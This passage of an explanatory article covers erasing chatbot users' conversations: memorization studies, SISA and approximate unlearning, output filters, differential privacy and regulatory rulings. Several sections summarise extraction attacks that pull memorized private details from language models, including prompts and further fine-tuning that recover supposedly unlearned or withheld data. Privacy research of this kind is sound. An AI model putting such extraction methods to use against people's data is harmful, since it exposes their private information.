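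Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can show it is unable to identify a person does not have to honour that person's erasure request, unless the person supplies extra information that makes identification possible. A user who still had the leaked photograph could send it to OpenAI, which could compare it with the images its agents had posted. The same method could work for text, since a long conversation contains many phrases that nobody else has written. But users would have to keep a copy of the conversation they wanted erased and send it back to the company. Masking also changes the text, so an exact search might fail.

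A company could instead keep a separate, well-guarded list showing which training copy came from which account. It could then delete a user's copies on request and notify people after a leak. But the data would no longer be anonymous in any strong sense, because a court could order the company to use the list, and a thief who stole both the list and the training data could match them up. To avoid a central list, the company could give each user a random code for their training copies and keep no record of who received which code. Users would then have to keep their own codes, and most would lose them.

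OpenAI's privacy policy does not state how soon after a conversation the company disassociates it from the user's account, so users cannot tell how long deletion remains fully effective. A simpler remedy would be for OpenAI to promise to leave every chat linked to its account for, say, 60 days before making a training copy. Users would then know how long they had to erase a conversation they regretted. The company could also delete its training copies after a fixed time, which would not require linking them to anyone's account.

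## Whether data can be removed from a trained model

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t; B_t).$$

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each calculated to reduce the model's error on a batch of examples. The weights keep no link to the batch, so they don't change when a company later deletes the chat log or the training copy. The company also can't undo a conversation's effect just by subtracting the step it caused, because every later step started from weights that the conversation had already changed and would have come out slightly differently without it.

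A conversation can influence a model's weights even if nobody can get its text back out. A membership test looks for that influence by checking whether the model treats a text differently from similar text it never saw, while an extraction test tries to make the model write the text out. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) found that success at one is a poor predictor of success at the other. On several models, their membership test scored above 0.96 at telling training examples from unseen ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same kind of test scored only 0.544 at predicting which private details they could extract. Someone who wants to keep a secret mainly needs extraction to fail, but someone who objects to having helped train the model would want the influence removed too.

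### How much models reproduce from private text

No public study appears to have measured how much a commercial chatbot reproduces from its own users' chats. Outsiders don't know which chats a company trained on, so they have nothing to compare the output with. The closest evidence comes from much smaller open models, which researchers can fine-tune on private text themselves.

Noor and colleagues planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models with one to two billion weights. Each detail appeared between 1 and 50 times. They gave each model the words that came before a detail and checked whether it produced the detail. The models rarely produced details that had appeared once. Google's Gemma-2-2B produced 46.9% of those that had appeared five times and 88.1% of those that had appeared ten times. The newer Gemma-3-1B produced almost none of those that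 had appeared ten times, but 61.7% of those that had appeared fifty times.

This is close to a worst case, because the model was trained to give the private detail as its answer. When a company fine-tunes a chatbot on conversations, the user's messages usually serve only as context. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested that arrangement in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B to write follow-up plans, with people's names in the input but not in the plans. Then they gave it the passage leading up to a name, plus the name's first letter. Before fine-tuning, the model completed 25 names correctly (15 different names), presumably by guessing common ones, since it had never seen the records. After fine-tuning, it completed about 46 on average over repeated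 runs, but only about 14 different names.

The text a user types is therefore probably safer than the chatbot's reply, unless the reply repeats it, as a redrafted letter or a corrected CV would.

In one experiment with real chats, *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined Tulu 3, an open model trained partly on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They used the model's internal activity to distinguish conversations in the training set from others, with a score of at most about 0.6. This is weak evidence that the conversations influenced the model, and the study did not test whether the model could reproduce them.

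### What raises the risk

In some experiments, repeated training data was much easier to extract from the model. When Noor and colleagues put the same 50 details into Gemma-2-2B's training data at different frequencies, the extraction rate rose from zero at one repetition to 98% at fifty. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for programming code, with extraction rates of 23.7% for samples with one duplicate and 45.1% for those with two.

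In the hospital records, however, frequency explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model reproduced a name. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when Szep and colleagues made the training steps about ten times larger. They suspect that a model mostly retains what helps with its task. If so, a chatbot is most likely to memorize details that a user repeats and the chatbot has to copy, such as the phone number in an email signature that someone pastes in with every draft.

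Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models are also more likely to memorize rare sequences word for word, especially those without much context. A password is a good example. A model could hardly guess it, so if it appears in the output, the model has almost certainly memorized it.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Staufer tested 15 models with 410 million to 70 billion weights, and the larger ones generally contained more facts about particular people. But those facts came mostly from the web. The code study extracted more fine-tuning data from a model with three billion weights than from one with fifteen billion, and Szep and colleagues found no consistent increase in leakage after fine-tuning among models with 8 to 12 billion. Extrapolating from any of these results to a commercial chatbot would be risky.

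### Whether reinforcement learning leaves less

Reinforcement learning seems to leave much less retrievable text than fine-tuning. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of using the same code examples to train a small Google model. The model memorized 17.6% of the examples when fine-tuned on them directly, but only 0.9% when they were used to train the reward model instead. When the examples served only as prompts for reinforcement learning, the model memorized under 0.5%, even after 70 passes through the data.

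However, some companies skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences between replies. With one such method, two other models memorized 18.2% and 19.5% of the examples, about as much as with fine-tuning. How much a model memorizes from a reply that a user rated with a thumbs up may therefore depend on a technical choice that the user never sees. Reinforcement learning also doesn't reliably remove what a model memorized in earlier training. After reinforcement learning, the Google model still reproduced between 43% and 47% of 319 examples that it had memorized during fine-tuning.

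Dai and colleagues' work suggests why the methods differ. They trained a model on maths problems and ran a membership test on the written solutions. The test scored 0.908 after two rounds of fine-tuning and 0.494, no better than guessing, after a comparable amount of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning pushes the model toward the exact words of a solution, whereas their reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct and properly formatted final answer. The model still did better on problems it had trained on than on new ones, so the training had left some trace.

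That trace can include text. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) got an open model to write out, word for word, some of the questions used in its reinforcement learning, which surprised them. Their method requires control over hidden formatting that commercial chatbots normally don't let users change.

### Exact unlearning

Exact unlearning produces a model that is statistically the same as one trained without the deleted data. The obvious method is to retrain from scratch, and a method called SISA is designed to reduce the computation this takes. The company splits the training data into shards, trains a sub-model on each, and combines their answers, for example by a vote. When a user asks for deletion, the company removes the user's data from the shard that contains it and retrains only that sub-model. It can reduce retraining further by adding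 each shard's data in slices and saving a copy of the sub-model before each slice, so that retraining starts from the slice that contained the deleted data.

With 20 equal shards, one request means retraining on 5% of the data. But requests add up quickly. If 100 requests fall on shards at random, each shard has a $0.95^{100}$ chance, or about 0.6%, of escaping all of them. The expected number of shards to retrain is

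$$20 \times (1 - 0.95^{100}) \approx 19.9,$$

so the company has to retrain almost everything. Even ten requests would hit about eight shards. OpenAI's 2024 rate of more than 2,000 deletion requests a day comes to 100 in little over an hour, although many of those users may have had no chats in a training set.

The calculation also assumes that all of a user's chats are in one shard. The company can only arrange this if it knows whose chats they are, and disassociation removes the link between chats and users. A sub-model trained on a twentieth of the data will also usually be worse than a model trained on all of it. A more practical version might train one shared model on text from other sources and use shards only for the conversations, a much smaller set. Frequent requests would still force frequent retraining, but each round would take far less computation.

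### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. Many of them minimize a sum such as

$$\lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r,$$

according to the survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. $L_f$ is low when the model no longer produces the unwanted data, $L_r$ is low when it still does well on everything else, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. This is much cheaper than retraining. But a low total shows only that the model does well on the measures that the developer chose, and the data may still come out another way.

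In a small demonstration in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) edited an open model to change its answer about the US president's last name. The edit worked on the question they targeted, but a related question still produced the original answer. Staufer cites several studies in which people recovered supposedly unlearned information with carefully written prompts or a little further training.

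Further training can bring out hidden data even when nobody intends it to. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, asked open models for the email addresses of 200 people in the Enron archive, a public collection of a failed energy company's emails. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, recalled 15.5% of the addresses. After reinforcement learning on general-knowledge questions that contained no personal data, it recalled 37%. Recall of made-up addresses in a control group stayed at zero, so the model was not simply guessing more freely. It also refused no less often than before.

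Zhang and Mireshghallah had not tried to unlearn the addresses beforehand, so this is only indirect evidence about unlearning. Still, companies keep training their models, and a deletion that passes every test today could fail after an unrelated update. Xu and colleagues conclude that current evaluations cannot show that data stays removed after later updates. A company that relied on approximate unlearning would need to repeat its tests after each update.

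### Output filters

An output filter checks a chatbot's replies and blocks those that contain certain information. It can be ready within the GDPR's one-month deadline, and it protects people's information from ordinary users. But the filter does not change the model's weights, so the data remains in the model and could be exposed if the filter fails or someone obtains the model without it.

A filter also needs something to match against. To block a particular phone number, the company has to keep the number or some coded form of it, even when the user has asked for it to be erased. Matching exact words also misses paraphrases. Barbero and colleagues estimate that text matching undercounted what they could extract by at least a factor of ten, because it missed training examples that the model had reproduced with trivial changes.

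Companies can also train a model to withhold private information, which hides data in a similar way. In Szep and colleagues' largest test of this approach, the training cut the number of different names that a model with eight billion weights completed from 29 to 3. Further training can undo this effect, however. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's API and recovered pieces of New York Times articles that it had memorized earlier.

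### Differential privacy

Differential privacy works in advance, by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one lacks a particular user's data. A randomized training method $M$ satisfies differential privacy if, for every set $S$ of possible resulting models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta,$$

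and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. Suppose $S$ contains all the models that would reveal a user's phone number, and that training without the user's chats would produce such a model one time in a million. With $\varepsilon = 2$, training with the chats can raise this to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus $\delta$, which should be tiny. With $\varepsilon = 5$ the limit is about 148 in a million.

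The usual method limits how far each example can move the weights at each step and then adds random noise. This protects single examples, but a chatbot user may contribute hundreds. If the guarantee covers one conversation with $\varepsilon = 2$, the factor grows from $e^2$ to $e^{100}$ for someone with 50 conversations, which is too large to give any meaningful protection. $D$ and $D'$ should therefore differ by all of one user's chats, and the company has to limit the combined effect of those chats. To do this, it needs to know which chats came from the same user, but a random code for each user would be enough.

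Existing work mostly protects smaller units. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a Google model with one billion weights, trained entirely with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies differential privacy to single prompts in reinforcement learning.

Differential privacy can protect data better in practice than its formal guarantee implies. With $\varepsilon = 5$, Noor and colleagues extracted none of their planted details in 9,600 attempts, even those that appeared 50 times. It was less effective for names in tests by Szep and colleagues, whose model with eight billion weights completed 29 different names with or without differential privacy. Many of these were probably guesses, since the model had completed 41 before fine-tuning.

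Differential privacy substantially lowers a model's quality. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gets about a third right, it cut the accuracy of Noor and colleagues' Llama model from 79% to 47%, and that of Gemma-2-2B from 87% to 74%. Google's team found no memorization in VaultGemma, but rated it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Private pre-training also does not protect data added later. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma revealed 45.8% of the details that appeared 50 times. Chats often enter at the fine-tuning stage, so a company would need to apply differential privacy there.

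### What regulators have required

The nearest precedent for erasing chats is a US case about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely, and of keeping transcripts even after parents had asked for deletion. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain recordings and inactive child profiles, and stop creating or improving its models with data that people had asked it to delete. The settlement did not require Amazon to delete models it had already trained.

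The FTC has gone further in other cases. On the same day, it announced a settlement requiring Ring, Amazon's home camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from videos its staff had reviewed unlawfully. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. All three companies settled, so no court decided when the law requires a company to delete a model. The systems were also fairly specialized, and a regulator would probably hesitate to order the deletion of a general-purpose chatbot over one user's data.

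In Europe, the right to erasure applies to a model's weights only if they count as personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that they do not, and Denmark's took a similar view in 2023. On this view, training turns text into abstract mathematical relationships, and a model is more like a statistical report than a file about anyone. The Hamburg authority concluded that people can demand erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model itself.

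Nolte and colleagues reply that the format of data makes no legal difference. A photograph stored as a JPEG is also just numbers until a program decodes it, and it is still personal data if it shows an identifiable person. They argue that a model is personal data too if someone can get a person's details out of it by reasonable means. The extraction experiments are evidence against the claim that models never contain personal data. But researchers failed to recover many of the details that appear only once in the training data, at least with the methods they tried.

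In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". A model is anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it, through a deliberate attack or ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators have to assess this case by case, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order the company to erase part of the dataset or, where proportionate, the model itself.

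Later rulings have not settled the dispute. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that data stripped of names can be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder can identify the people in it. A chatbot company that still has the original chats might therefore be treated differently from an outsider who has only the model. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained memorized song lyrics, while a London court held that an image model's weights were not a copy of the pictures used to train it. Both were copyright cases, so they are only indirectly relevant to erasure.

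The EDPB expects companies to document why they consider a model anonymous, so a user does not have to prove that extraction is possible. But to show that a model won't reproduce a particular user's chats, a company has to test it on those chats, and it may no longer be able to find them if it has deleted them or disassociated them from the user.
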